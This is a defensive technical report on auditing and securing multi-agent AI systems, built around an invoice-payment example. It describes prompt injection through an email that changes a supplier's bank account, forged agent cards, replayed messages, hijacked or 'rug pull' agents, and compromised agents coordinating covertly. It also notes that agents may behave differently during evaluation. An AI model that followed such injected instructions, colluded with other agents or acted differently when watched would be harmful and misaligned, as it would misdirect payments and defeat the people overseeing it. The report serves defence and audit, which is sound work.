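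An assessor checking least privilege in the invoice system would first examine the scope of every token and compare it with the work each agent does. In an interview, the assessor might ask who gave the payments agent write access to the supplier register, and whether paying invoices requires it. To test the control, the assessor could present the mail agent's token to a test copy of the bank's interface and confirm that the interface rejects it.

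Assessors usually combine examination, interviews and testing because each finds different faults. A well-kept list of permissions may describe last year's system, which testing would reveal. To learn that engineers lend the payments agent's token to other programs during outages, assessors would have to ask them. Examination and interviews can both be done without testing the running system, so an assessment that relies on them may only confirm what the company believes about its agents.

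### OWASP's "Verify that" requirements

Version 1.0 of OWASP's Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS) has 12 chapters containing 191 requirements, each written as a check that begins with "Verify that". According to a pre-release copy of OWASP's *Preface*, an assessor must be able to determine conformance objectively through testing, inspection or audit, and the standard excludes subjective or aspirational advice. It also excludes governance and risk management, for which OWASP refers readers to other frameworks.

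In *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, chapter 9 covers orchestration and agents, and chapter 10 covers MCP. Beard lists the main subjects of chapter 9 as limits on how long and how far agents can run, human approval for high-impact actions, tool isolation, agent identity, authorization at the moment of action, and a way to shut agents down. Chapter 10 includes checking the access token in every request and screening tool responses for injected instructions.

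Requirement C9.4.3, for example, reads: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." Rotation means replacing a credential with a new one, so that a stolen copy stops working. An auditor can check this quickly by comparing the schedule with the dates on which the company issued its credentials. But a company that replaced them every five years would pass if that was the interval in its schedule. NIST's parameters have the same weakness, because there too the organisation chooses the number on which most of the protection depends.

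OWASP's *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, an April 2026 draft of the chapter, combined scheduled rotation, rotation at signs of compromise, rapid revocation, and quarantine of suspect agents in one requirement, 9.4.4. An auditor who found regular rotation but no quarantine would have had no clear verdict to give. The released version, C9.4.3, covers much less but is easier to judge.

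The numbering changed too. In the April draft, 9.4.3 required tamper-evident logs, so a contract that cited only "9.4.3" could refer to either of two unrelated safeguards. OWASP recommends including the version in every reference, as in v1.0-C9.4.3, and locks the text of each version after release.

Each requirement belongs to one of three levels. Level 1 is for every AI system, including internal tools. Level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and OWASP recommends it as the minimum for most production systems. Level 3 is for critical infrastructure, regulated industries and other settings where sophisticated attackers are expected. The invoice company should aim for at least Level 2. It could reasonably treat the payments agent as a high-value target and apply Level 3 to that agent and everything that can instruct it.

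A separate research wiki has a three-column entry for every requirement. The first column lists the attacks and incidents that the requirement addresses. The second covers verification, with audit steps, tools and evidence to collect. The third records gaps, including how mature the available tools are and which research questions remain open. The third column is especially useful because the field is young, and a requirement may be clear before there is a reliable way to test it.

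SP 800-53 and AISVS complement each other. SP 800-53 applies to any information system and covers staff, procedures and suppliers as well as technology. AISVS covers only technical safeguards and is worded much like a test plan. The invoice company could use SP 800-53 to decide who is responsible for reviewing its agents' privileges and AISVS to check what the agents can actually do.

### Rewriting a rule for the invoice system

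Suppose the invoice company's security policy includes the rule "The payments agent should act only on trusted instructions." This rule would not have stopped the malicious email, because the instruction to change the account number came from the orchestrator, which the company trusts. The rule also leaves the decision to the payments agent, whose model cannot reliably determine where the number originated.

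A testable version might read:

> Verify that the supplier register rejects any change to a bank account number unless a clerk has approved that number for that supplier within the previous 24 hours.

The new wording moves the decision from a language model to the software that runs the register. It also applies whichever agent makes the request, so it covers both a hijacked orchestrator and someone who has stolen the payments agent's token. The current system would fail this requirement because the payments agent can write to the register without anyone's approval.

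An auditor would want several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it would establish |
|---|---|
| A list of every account and interface that can write to the register or grant an approval | No agent can approve its own request or bypass the check |
| Test changes with no approval, an expired approval, and an approval for a different number | The register rejects all of them |
| A test change with a valid approval | The register accepts it, so the rejections do not come from a broken connection |
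| Every account change in the past three months, matched to an approval | The rule held in ordinary use |
| The history of changes to the register's software and settings since the test | The tested system is the one now running |
| An interview with the clerk | How the clerk decides whether a new number is genuine |

The interview could well matter most. If the clerk approves a number by comparing it with the supplier's email, the attacker's number will match, and the company will lose the money even though the first control worked as written. The company therefore needs a second requirement, such as "Verify that each approval records a call to a telephone number that the company held before it received the request."

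One sentence of policy can contain several requirements. OWASP's April draft divided human approval into four: the request shows its full details, and the approval applies only to those details, works only once, and expires. The rewritten rule covers the exact number and the time limit, so the company would have to add the others. A company can also easily have an excellent approval policy and no mechanism that enforces it. The draft required separate evidence for the policy that says which actions need approval, the mechanism that blocks them, and the log that records the decision.

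### The joint government guidance

The most relevant government advice on agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. The document is general guidance, with no requirement levels or certificate.

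One of its invented scenarios resembles the invoice system. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool connected to the procurement agent and uses the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. The actions run under a trusted identity, so they look legitimate in the audit logs, which delays detection.

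Another scenario shows the spread between agents more explicitly. A customer support agent checks its permissions at start-up and then relies on the stored answer. When an attacker compromises a scheduling component from an outside company, the agent keeps calling sensitive functions that should need a fresh check each time. Poor separation then lets the attacker move to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Both this scenario and the invoice system illustrate how the risks combine, but they are not evidence that such attacks have happened.

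Some of the recommendations would be easier to audit than others. One is to deny access to any agent or cryptographic key missing from a trusted registry, which would become an audit check with little more than "Verify that" added to the front. Another is that agents "should consider the trust level of data sources when making decisions", but an auditor could not observe whether an agent had done so or know how much consideration was enough.

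A subtler problem arises when a recommendation names a mechanism that does not achieve its stated purpose. The agencies advise authenticating all calls between agents with mutual TLS, in which both ends of an encrypted connection prove who they are, "to ensure non-repudiation". Non-repudiation means that a sender cannot later deny having sent a message. Mutual TLS protects a connection while it lasts, but does not leave a signed record of each message that would convince a third party. An auditor who confirmed that the connections used mutual TLS would therefore not have established non-repudiation. If the invoice company and its supplier later disagreed about who had sent a new account number, the company would need signed messages.

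Two recommendations would require changes at the invoice company. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a human approve high-stakes actions as well. The company already has two agents approve payments above 10,000 euros, and its clerk can stop a payment. But payments don't require the clerk's approval, so they go out even when the clerk is at lunch.

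The agencies' other, more drastic recommendation is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Changing bank details and paying invoices are neither, so on a strict reading the company should not have a payments agent at all. The company could keep most of the benefit by letting the agent prepare payments and having a person release them. This seems a reasonable compromise for large or unusual payments. With hundreds of small invoices a week, though, people would probably begin to approve them without looking, and the log would mostly record approvals of payments nobody had checked.

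### Risk lists, scores and certificates

The December 2025 *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* lists risks rather than controls. SecureW2's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* describes the list as covering the highest-impact security failures in agent systems, including goal hijacking, tool misuse and cascading failures. Companies cannot comply with a list of risks, but they can use it to check that their controls address each one. Two entries deal most directly with lateral movement and impersonation.

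OWASP's ASI03 entry, Identity and Privilege Abuse, covers how agents inherit, delegate and store authority. An orchestrator may pass on all of its permissions when the task needs only one. An agent may keep a credential in memory and later use it for someone else, or act on a permission that has changed since the task began. The entry also covers fake agents that claim a trusted identity, and the confused deputy problem. OWASP's remedies include limiting permissions to one task and a short time, keeping each user's session separate, and checking authorization again before each privileged step.

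ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication, covers agents exchanging messages without adequate checks on the sender, content and meaning. An attacker may read, alter, replay or forge these messages, get two agents to use an older and weaker version of a protocol, or register a false agent in the directory where agents look each other up. The remedies include encrypted channels with authentication at both ends, signed messages, protection against replay, and directories that verify their entries.

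The invoice company's malicious email falls mainly under ASI03, because every message comes from its true sender but authority is misused. If a compromised router replaced an account number on its way to the payments agent, that attack would fall under ASI07, the communication risk. Signing messages would expose the router's change but would not stop the email attack, so a company that fixed only ASI07 could still lose the same payment.

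OWASP also has a system for scoring the severity of such risks, called AIVSS. Version 0.8 uses a different list of ten risks, which lists agent identity impersonation separately from access control violations and from the exploitation of multi-agent orchestration. Its scoring is based on what it calls the amplification principle, that an agent is a "force multiplier" for risk. In BodySnatcher, for example, a powerful agent turned a limited impersonation flaw into administrator access.

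The ratings behind a severity score are typically ordinal, which means that they rank cases without measuring the distance between them. "High" is worse than "medium", but nobody has established that it is twice as bad, or that the step from low to medium equals the step from medium to high. A formula that adds or multiplies such ratings may therefore produce a score that is more precise than the judgements behind it justify. The invoice company could use the scores to decide which of its weaknesses to fix first, but it should not conclude that a risk scored 8 is twice as serious as one scored 4, or treat a score as the probability of an attack.

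The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes a catalogue more like NIST's. Its AI Controls Matrix has 18 domains, and separate guidelines explain the controls for different types of companies. Under the *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), a company that builds applications on top of models is accountable for controls in its own infrastructure and products. Another set of guidelines is for providers that combine models, applications and data sources from several companies.

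That second set matters for lateral movement because an attack may cross from one company's component to another's. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* directs auditors to check that independent assessments cover entire workflows and data flows, including connected third-party models and services. Auditors also look for declarations that the assessors have no ties to any vendor with a component in the system. If the invoice company had bought its orchestrator from such a provider, it could ask for the assessment results before connecting the bank.

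Vendors can have their agents certified against AIUC-1, a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. An independent auditor reviews the vendor's safeguards, and the process includes technical tests of the agent. For a buyer with no security team, a certificate is much easier to use than a catalogue of controls. The buyer still needs to check which product and configuration the auditor examined, because connecting a certified agent to a bank account, for example, creates a system the auditor did not examine.

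The number of documents is still growing. On 2 September, OWASP (2026) announced an Agent Control Standard and a new edition of its Top 10 for applications built on language models. Companies would probably gain more from properly testing the controls in one catalogue than from mapping their systems to every list.

### What an audit can establish

An audit can show that a particular system met specific requirements at the time of the audit. This is useful because many of the weaknesses described in the previous sections are ordinary ones that a competent auditor would find, such as agents that share one API key, a secret that is identical for every customer, or a token that permits far more than the task requires.

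Showing that the requirements were the right ones is much harder. The invoice system could pass every check on credentials, encryption and permissions and still pay the attacker, because the fault is in the route from the inbox to the register. An auditor who checks the agents one at a time has no reason to look at that route. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly call analysis of individual components insufficient and recommend methods that examine how people, models and tools interact.

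How much a test proves depends on what enforces the control. The supplier register either has a valid approval or does not, and it will give the same result tomorrow if nobody changes the software, so a few well-chosen tests can establish a great deal. A language model may respond differently to the same prompt, so one refusal is weak evidence that it will refuse again. If the company relied on the payments agent to recognise suspicious requests, the auditor would need many trials, a stated failure rate, and attackers who adapt to the defence. That is reason enough to put the most important restrictions in ordinary software where possible.

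The agencies are pessimistic about current methods for testing agents. They write that evaluations may be sensitive to minor changes in meaning, vary with the scenario and only partly capture real conditions, making reliable validation "nearly impossible". They also warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation. These concerns seem fair for defences that depend on the model's behaviour, but may be too pessimistic for controls like the supplier register, which do not depend on it.

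Auditors usually draw their samples from logs, where a hijacked agent's actions look like normal work. An auditor can therefore report that a log is complete without being able to tell which account changes were legitimate. Recording where each new account number first came from would help, but this has to be built into the system before an attack.

Audits also go out of date. In the January outline, NIST notes that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a predictive model's behaviour. The same is probably true of an agent when its owner switches models, edits its instructions or connects another tool. If the model changes every few months, an annual audit would be out of date for much of the year. An audit report should therefore identify the versions it covers, and the company should decide in advance which changes require a new test.

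The company cannot directly control the supplier's agent, but it can write specific AISVS requirements into the contract, which is one of the uses OWASP intends for them, and ask for an independent report. Such a report could show that the supplier protects its credentials and restricts its agent's tools, but not whether the agent has started following an instruction injected into a document it read after the audit.

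## Proving which agent sent a message

A contract can require the supplier to prove its agent's identity, but the two companies still have to agree on what counts as proof. Names and email addresses are easy to copy, so controls against impersonation rely on pairs of cryptographic keys. An agent keeps its private key secret and gives out its public key. It signs a message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. The signature depends on every byte of the message, so changing one digit of an account number invalidates the signature.

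An impostor must therefore steal the supplier's private key or get the company to accept a different public key as the supplier's. Most of the effort in agent identity goes into making sure that a public key belongs to the agent it is attributed to.

### An identity for each running agent

A certificate links a public key to a name. A certificate authority, an organisation or program that the receiver already trusts, signs the two together. The receiver checks the signature, the name and the expiry date. It then makes the sender prove that it holds the matching private key, so an attacker cannot impersonate the sender with a copied certificate alone.

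For programs, issuing the first certificate is the awkward part. If the mail agent needs a password to obtain one, someone has to store that password where the agent can read it, and a thief may find it there. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, avoids the stored password through attestation, in which a program receives its identity because of facts about where and how it runs. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, describe SPIFFE and its implementation, SPIRE, as one way to identify and authenticate agents. SPIRE works roughly as follows:

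1. An administrator registers a name for each program, for example that whatever runs under a certain service account on the payments server is the payments agent.
2. A helper program on that server proves to the central SPIRE server which machine it is running on, using evidence from the cloud provider or the hardware.
3. When the payments agent requests its identity, the helper asks the operating system which account and container the request came from.
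4. If the answers match the registration, the payments agent receives a private key and a short-lived certificate with its name.

SPIRE's documentation calls the helper an "agent" too, although it contains no language model.

The name belongs to the registration, so five copies of the mail agent under one registration would share a name. To know which copy sent a message, the company has to register each one separately or log the certificate's serial number. Attestation also covers only the facts the helper examines, which don't include the text an agent's model has read.

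### Decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials

SPIFFE suits the company's own three agents because the company controls the machines they run on, but it does not control the supplier's machines. One alternative is a decentralised identifier (DID), a globally unique identifier that the agent's operator creates and manages. Looking up a DID returns a document with the agent's public keys, and the agent proves control of the identifier by using a matching private key.

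Anyone can create a decentralized identifier (DID), so a DID shows only that the same party is present each time. To show who that party is, an agent can present a verifiable credential, which is a signed statement from an issuer, such as a trade register's statement that a certain DID belongs to the supplier. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski, 2026) explains that the agent holds the credential and presents it when necessary, and the verifier checks the issuer's signature and whether the credential is active, expired or revoked. Nobody can edit a credential, so if the facts change, the issuer revokes it and issues another.

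The design puts the DID documents and the list of revoked credentials on a permissioned blockchain, a shared ledger to which only approved parties can write. The credentials themselves stay with the agents, which keeps sensitive details off a record that nobody can erase. Instead of trusting certificate authorities, the company would have to decide which credential issuers to trust.

### Finding the right agent

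Before the orchestrator can contact the supplier's agent, it needs that agent's Agent Card, the public description that A2A uses. It can fetch the card from a fixed location on the supplier's domain, look it up in a registry, or use a copy configured by an administrator. According to AG2's *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for an agent-building toolkit, a forged card can direct calls to another host, remove a login requirement, or advertise abilities that the real agent lacks.

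A2A therefore allows the supplier to sign the card. The same card can be written with its fields in a different order or with extra spaces, and each version would need a different signature. The supplier therefore converts the card to a standard form, without the signature field, before signing it. The orchestrator converts the card it receives in the same way and uses the supplier's public key to check the signature against the result. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that both of the protocol's software kits include functions for this. According to AG2, the signature remains useful after the card has passed through a registry or a cache, whereas an encrypted connection protects the card only in transit.

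The signature's header may include an address from which the orchestrator can download the public key. A forger could sign a false card with their own key and give that key's address, and the signature would verify. The check therefore works only if the orchestrator accepts keys only from addresses it already associates with the supplier, or keeps its own store of trusted keys.

A2A Project's *Agent Discovery* leaves how agents register outside the protocol, so each registry's operator decides how carefully to check new agents. Budzyn and colleagues warn of agents whose names are misspellings or synonyms of a real agent's name, which an orchestrator's model may treat as equivalent to the original or even choose over it. Signing does not prevent this, because the lookalike's owner can legitimately sign its card.

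The invoice company has little reason to search for suppliers automatically. It can configure each supplier's address and key by hand when it signs the contract, and change them when the supplier moves its agent. *Agent Discovery*, a later version of the same guide, lists this upkeep as a drawback of direct configuration, but it seems like little work if suppliers rarely move their agents.

### Authenticating both ends of the connection

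Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, usually requires only the server to present a certificate. The client identifies itself afterwards, often with a bearer token that works for anyone who copies it. In mutual TLS, both sides present certificates and prove that they hold the private keys before either sends any content. Budzyn and colleagues argue that agents should use mutual TLS because they connect as peers and either one could be an impostor.

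Mutual TLS can also make a stolen token much less useful, as long as the receiver checks that the token and the certificate belong to the same agent. If the receiver checks them separately, a thief could use their own certificate with the stolen token.

TLS protects a message only within a single connection. Many companies end incoming TLS connections at a gateway, which inspects the traffic and forwards it to the right program over a second connection. The orchestrator would then have proof only that the gateway contacted it, and would rely on the gateway to identify the original sender and pass the message on unchanged. An attacker who controlled the gateway could change a message without breaking any encryption.

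### Signing and dating each message

A signature on the message itself remains valid across gateways and routers. It should cover the message's content, sender, intended recipient, task number and time. If it covered only the words "Yes, this invoice is genuine", an attacker could attach the signed sentence to a different invoice.

A message's format can affect whether its signature remains valid when the message is forwarded. Budzyn and colleagues note that a program that receives JSON, the text format used by many web services, may write it out slightly differently when passing it on. The meaning stays the same, but the bytes change and the signature fails. They propose a binary format called CBOR inside a signed envelope called COSE, which intermediaries can forward without rewriting. Another solution is to convert the JSON to a standard form first, as A2A does for Agent Cards, but this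 works only if every party converts it in exactly the same way.

A valid signature stays valid when someone sends the message again. To prevent such a replay, the sender can include a timestamp and a nonce, a random value used only once. A receiver that checked only nonces would have to remember every nonce it had seen, while one that checked only timestamps would accept a second copy that arrived quickly. With both, the receiver can reject anything older than, say, two minutes and remember nonces for only that long. If the orchestrator runs on several servers, they need a shared list of nonces, or an attacker could send a copy to each server.

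An honest agent may also repeat a message if the reply to the first one gets lost. A receiver that treats the retry as a new order might pay twice, so it should recognise the repeated task and return the earlier result. A2A includes similar advice for its push notifications, the updates an agent sends about a long task, because the network may deliver one more than once.

### Replacing and cancelling credentials

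Even careful companies lose keys. Scheduled rotation limits how long a stolen copy works, while revocation cancels the key early. If the payments agent's certificate lasts an hour and someone steals its private key five minutes after issue, the thief can use it for 55 minutes without revocation. A 24-hour certificate would extend that to almost a day.

Revocation shortens this time only if the other agents learn about it. In the architecture of Budzyn and colleagues, a revoked agent can no longer renew its certificate. Its current certificate still works until it expires, unless the other side checks the registry during the handshake, the exchange that opens a connection. Even with that check, the blockchain takes a short time to confirm the revocation. TLS checks certificates when a connection starts, so the company would also have to close any connections that are already open.

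When a supplier routinely rotates its signing keys, the old and new keys need to overlap for a time, or legitimate agents will reject one another. The supplier can publish its new public key before retiring the old one, and A2A allows a card to have several signatures for this reason. A2A also forbids clients to verify a card with an expired or revoked key, but its section on card signing doesn't specify how a client would learn that a key has been revoked.

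Tokens need similar care. NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse on 15 September.

### One exchange with the supplier's agent

Suppose that the orchestrator wants the supplier's agent to confirm invoice 4471, for 8,200 euros. With all the controls in place, the exchange has five steps:

| Step | What one side sends | What the other side checks |
|---|---|---|
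| 1 | The supplier's server sends the signed Agent Card | The orchestrator checks the signature with the public key it has stored since the contract began |
| 2 | The supplier's agent presents its certificate and proves it holds the private key | The orchestrator checks the issuer, the name and the dates |
| 3 | The orchestrator presents its own certificate and the same kind of proof | The supplier's agent makes the same checks and confirms that the name belongs to a customer |
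| 4 | The orchestrator sends a signed question with the recipient, task number, time and a nonce | The supplier's agent checks the signature, that it is the recipient, that the time is recent and that the nonce is new |
| 5 | The supplier's agent sends a signed answer that repeats the question's nonce and adds the time | The orchestrator checks the signature, the time and the match with its question |

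**A forged card** fails in step 1. A criminal who has broken into a registry can replace the supplier's card but cannot sign the replacement with the supplier's key. If the orchestrator skipped this check, the forged card might well pass step 2, because the criminal could hold a genuine certificate for the server listed in the card.

**A replayed message** fails in step 5. Suppose a criminal controls the company's router, behind the point where the TLS connection ends, and has kept an old answer in which the supplier's agent confirmed a different invoice. The criminal sends it as the answer about invoice 4471. The signature is genuine, but the nonce belongs to an earlier question and the timestamp is too old. Replaying the orchestrator's question to the supplier's agent would fail in step 4 for similar reasons.

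**An expired credential** fails in step 2, before either side has sent any business data. The orchestrator cannot tell whether a thief is using an old key or the supplier forgot to renew its certificate. The company should decide beforehand how to handle this failure, because if the clerk accepts the confirmation by email instead, anyone who can cause a certificate error can bypass all five steps.

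### What A2A makes mandatory

Version 1.0 is still the version that products support. MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* list it for a release dated 2 November 2026. In a talk at AGNTCon + MCPCon Europe (2026), two of the protocol's maintainers called version 1.0 the first stable release and listed signed Agent Cards among its new capabilities. *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* also lists mutual TLS among the login methods that an agent can declare.

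The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* marks its rules with "must", "should" and "may". An implementation that breaks a "must" does not conform. A "should" allows exceptions for good reasons, and a "may" is optional.

| Control | Status in A2A |
|---|---|
| Encrypt connections in production | Mandatory |
| Authenticate every incoming request | Mandatory, by a method that the receiving agent declares |
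| Check the server's certificate | Recommended |
| Use mutual TLS | Optional, as one of several login methods |
| Sign the Agent Card | Optional |
| Verify at least one signature before trusting a card | Recommended |
| Reject expired or revoked keys when verifying a card | Mandatory |
| Rotate credentials and provide a way to revoke them | Recommended |
| Sign each message | Left to the deployer |
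| Use nonces or timestamps against replay | Left to the deployer |

The specification's chapters on authentication and security contain no rule on either subject in the last two rows. Two agents could therefore conform to A2A and still accept a forged card because the real supplier never signed its own, or accept a replayed answer. A single long-lived API key could also satisfy the mandatory check on every request.

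The A2A specification deliberately relies on ordinary web security and keeps identity out of the content of messages. This design is neither unusual nor careless, but an auditor who knows only that an organisation uses A2A knows very little about its protection against impersonation. *A2A Protocol*, an entry in an unofficial wiki, concludes that an organisation relying on A2A's security has to specify its own enforcement profile. The entry also reports that, by mid-2026, nobody had published a formal-methods review (a mathematical analysis of the design) of version 1.0.

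The two companies could write the missing rules into their contract and carry message signatures in an A2A extension, which adds data to a message under an agreed name. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) describes how extensions can carry identity information and cites the rule in A2A's guide that an extension must never provide a way around the agent's main security controls.

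### NIST's work on agent identity

The concept paper by Booth and colleagues comes from the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example security systems from commercial products. Published as a draft in February 2026, it proposes a project on agent identity and asks for comments, so it contains questions where a standard would have requirements. Its questions on identification and authentication are basic ones:

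- What information does an agent's identity need to include?
- Should that information be fixed, or change with each task?
- Should an identity belong to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries?
- What counts as strong authentication for an agent?
- How should organisations issue, update and revoke its keys?

Booth and colleagues name six standards or groups of standards that the project might use. SPIFFE and SPIRE would identify the running program, and OpenID Connect would carry information about who has logged in. The project could use SCIM to create, update and remove agents' accounts across several systems. The others are MCP and two standards for permissions, OAuth and Next Generation Access Control. The list does not include A2A or decentralised identifiers.

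The first project's scope explains much of this. It would cover agents inside an enterprise, where the organisation can see and control them, but not external agents from untrusted sources. The invoice company could use the results for its own three agents, but they would help less with the supplier's agent, where the risk of impersonation is probably greatest.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses to the paper. Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026) opened a series of NIST posts on agent identity on 27 August, and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) followed on 27 October. The NCCoE project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now has a summary of the comments and a resource hub, and accepts feedback continuously. The draft project description has not yet appeared. NIST eventually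 plans to produce a practice guide with a working example, which would be more useful to most companies than another list of principles.

### A post-quantum architecture, so far on paper

Budzyn and colleagues at the telecommunications company Orange in Poland go further than NIST and combine most of the controls in this section into one architecture. Agents have DIDs and single-task credentials, layered on top of SPIFFE certificates. They connect over mutual TLS and exchange signed CBOR messages. The least familiar part of the architecture concerns quantum computers.

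A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the mathematics behind today's common signatures and key exchanges. Replacements exist, but some are much larger. A signature takes 64 bytes in the widely used ECDSA scheme and 2,420 to 4,627 bytes in its post-quantum counterpart, ML-DSA, which is about 38 to 72 times as much. Because a handshake sends several signatures and keys, it may no longer fit in the first burst of data a connection allows, and the agents then have to wait for extra round trips. This delay comes from the size of the data rather than from computation. Budzyn and colleagues cite research showing that ML-DSA signatures are faster to verify than ECDSA ones.

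Budzyn and colleagues propose a remedy, KEMTLS-PDK, a redesigned handshake that other researchers developed. The orchestrator already has the public key of the supplier's agent and uses it to encrypt a random secret in its first message. Only the holder of the private key can recover the secret and continue the conversation, so the agent proves its identity without sending a signature or certificate. Budzyn and colleagues would put these public keys in the DID documents on the ledger, so the orchestrator gets them when it first looks up the other agent.

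There are no handshake measurements. The abstract says that the paper "evaluates" KEMTLS, but the evaluation is an argument from the design, and the conclusion describes the study as "primarily theoretical". Its evidence can be sorted as follows:

| Part of the architecture | Evidence in the paper |
|---|---|
| Sizes of ECDSA and ML-DSA signatures | Known properties of the algorithms |
| Speed of ML-DSA verification | A result cited from other researchers |
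| Shorter handshakes with KEMTLS-PDK between agents | Proposed, with measurement left to future work |
| Acceptable overhead from signed CBOR messages | An open question |
| Performance of the whole system under load | An open question |

The expected saving is plausible, but the orchestrator must check that the other agent's DID is still active before using a stored key, and the time taken by an online lookup could reduce the saving. Budzyn and colleagues first describe the ledger as a way of distributing keys and not as the root of trust, but later acknowledge that KEMTLS-PDK makes it the root of trust for those keys. Anyone able to replace an agent's key on the ledger could impersonate that agent.

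The invoice company doesn't need to wait for these questions to be settled. Budzyn and colleagues recommend starting with hybrid key exchange, which combines a current method with a post-quantum one, because the newer algorithms have had less scrutiny. They mention SIKE and Rainbow, two candidates that researchers broke late in NIST's selection process. Upgrading encryption is also more urgent than upgrading authentication, because an eavesdropper can record a conversation now and decrypt it years later, but nobody can use a future computer to impersonate the supplier in a handshake that has already ended.

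### When a relay hides the original sender

Most messages in the invoice system pass through more than one agent. The supplier's agent signs an answer, then the orchestrator reads it and writes a new task for the payments agent. The supplier's signature does not cover the new task, so the payments agent has no proof of what the supplier's agent wrote. According to Yang and colleagues, a message can also lose its origin during translation, summarization and state updates.

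The orchestrator could attach the supplier's original message, unchanged, to the task. The software that runs the supplier register could then compare the account number in the task with the one the supplier signed, and refuse any change that arrives without a signed original. The malicious email would also fail this check because it has no such signature. However, Budzyn and colleagues expect the envelope to grow with each agent that adds its own proof, so longer chains could eventually strain small devices.

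Forwarding a credential is much riskier than forwarding a signed message. In A2A, an agent that lacks permission for part of a task can pause and ask its client for it, and the client can pass the request up the chain. If the credential comes back down the chain, every agent in between sees it. The A2A specification therefore recommends delivering credentials directly to the agent that needs them. Where companies pass them along the chain, it recommends tying each credential to the requesting agent so that no other agent can use it.

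### Trust between two companies

Every check so far depends on something the checker already trusts, such as a certificate authority, a stored key or an issuer of credentials. Inside the invoice company, that can be its own SPIRE server. But the company and the supplier have no reason to trust each other's servers.

The companies can bridge the gap in several ways. They can use certificates from a public authority, which usually establish who controls a domain name but not whether that domain belongs to the firm that delivered the goods. They can exchange the root keys of their own identity systems. This gives stronger assurance, but each company then depends on how well the other issues identities. They can also accept credentials from a common issuer, or join a shared ledger and accept its rules for admitting members.

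For a few dozen suppliers, the simplest method may be best: an employee obtains each supplier's key during contracting and confirms it by calling a number the company already has. That does not work for a marketplace where thousands of agents meet for the first time. Yang and colleagues add that in such open systems the population can change during a task, as agents join, leave or start others. A hundred valid identities may then belong to one attacker, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of how many independent opinions there are.

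### Checking the content of a signed message

A valid signature does not rule out a hijacked sender, because a hijacked agent would sign the attacker's account number with the supplier's real key. Nor does it rule out what Budzyn and colleagues call a rug pull, in which a useful agent earns approval and a later update makes it malicious. The company can pin its own agents to a version it has examined, but for the supplier's agent it can check only the messages it receives.

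A schema check compares a message with a fixed description of its permitted fields and values. The A2A specification requires agents to validate input parameters and recommends that they reject messages with missing fields and limit the size of messages and files. The invoice company could add its own rules, such as requiring a positive amount and an account number with correct check digits. These rules would stop malformed messages and many accidental errors, but they would not stop a criminal from substituting their own valid account number for the supplier's.

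The specification recommends that implementations ignore fields they do not recognise, so that older software keeps working when the protocol changes. But if the orchestrator's software ignores an unknown field and still passes the whole message to its model, the model will read that field. The software should therefore remove everything the schema does not list before passing the message on.

A semantic check tests whether the message makes sense for the task. Ordinary software can do some of these checks by simple comparison, such as whether the answer concerns invoice 4471 and whether the amount matches the purchase order. Others need judgement, and a company might use a second language model to decide whether a request fits the conversation. That model reads the same untrusted text as the first and may be misled by the same instruction. It also cannot detect well-hidden meaning. Yang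 and colleagues give the example of two compromised agents that coordinate through a harmless-looking message that follows the protocol.

Budzyn and colleagues propose a more formal version, based on zero-knowledge proofs. Such a proof lets an agent show that its message satisfies an agreed rule without revealing the confidential data behind it. Checking the proof takes milliseconds, but producing it takes a lot of computation. The proof covers only what the rule expresses mathematically, so Budzyn and colleagues acknowledge that a false or malicious answer that obeys the rule still produces a valid proof.

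The most useful restriction may be to ask narrower questions. If the orchestrator accepts only "confirmed" or "rejected" about invoice 4471, the supplier's agent can't use a free-text reply to ask for the company's purchase history or suggest a new account number. This would have blocked the extra questions in Unit 42's session smuggling test. A hijacked agent could still answer "confirmed" to a false invoice, and the company would have to catch that by checking its own delivery records.

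## Limiting the authority one agent passes to another

An agent that proves its identity and signs every message may still be following an attacker's instructions. The damage then depends on what the agent is allowed to do itself and what it can get other agents to do for it.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its privileges for someone who lacks them. The usual textbook example is a compiler that has permission to write to a company's billing file. A user without access to that file names it as the output file, and the compiler overwrites the bills. Both permission checks pass because the user is allowed to run the compiler and the compiler is allowed to write to the file, but the system never checks whether the user is allowed to write to it.

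The payments agent is in the same position when it acts on a stranger's email. Two common ways of handing out credentials make this much more likely.

When several agents log in through a shared service account, the account needs enough permissions for the most demanding job, so every agent has those permissions all the time. *Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) traces the problem to an assumption in OAuth, the standard that many web services use to let an application act for a user. An OAuth authorization server issues the application an access token, and services assume that the user wants every request that carries the token. That was reasonable when fixed code decided what the application did. When a language model chooses the steps and several agents share a login, a service can't tell which agent sent a request or whether the user wanted it.

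The other is the forwarded user token. When an employee starts a task, the orchestrator passes the employee's own token to each agent that helps. Each agent can then do whatever the token allows until it expires, and the bank's log shows only the employee's name.

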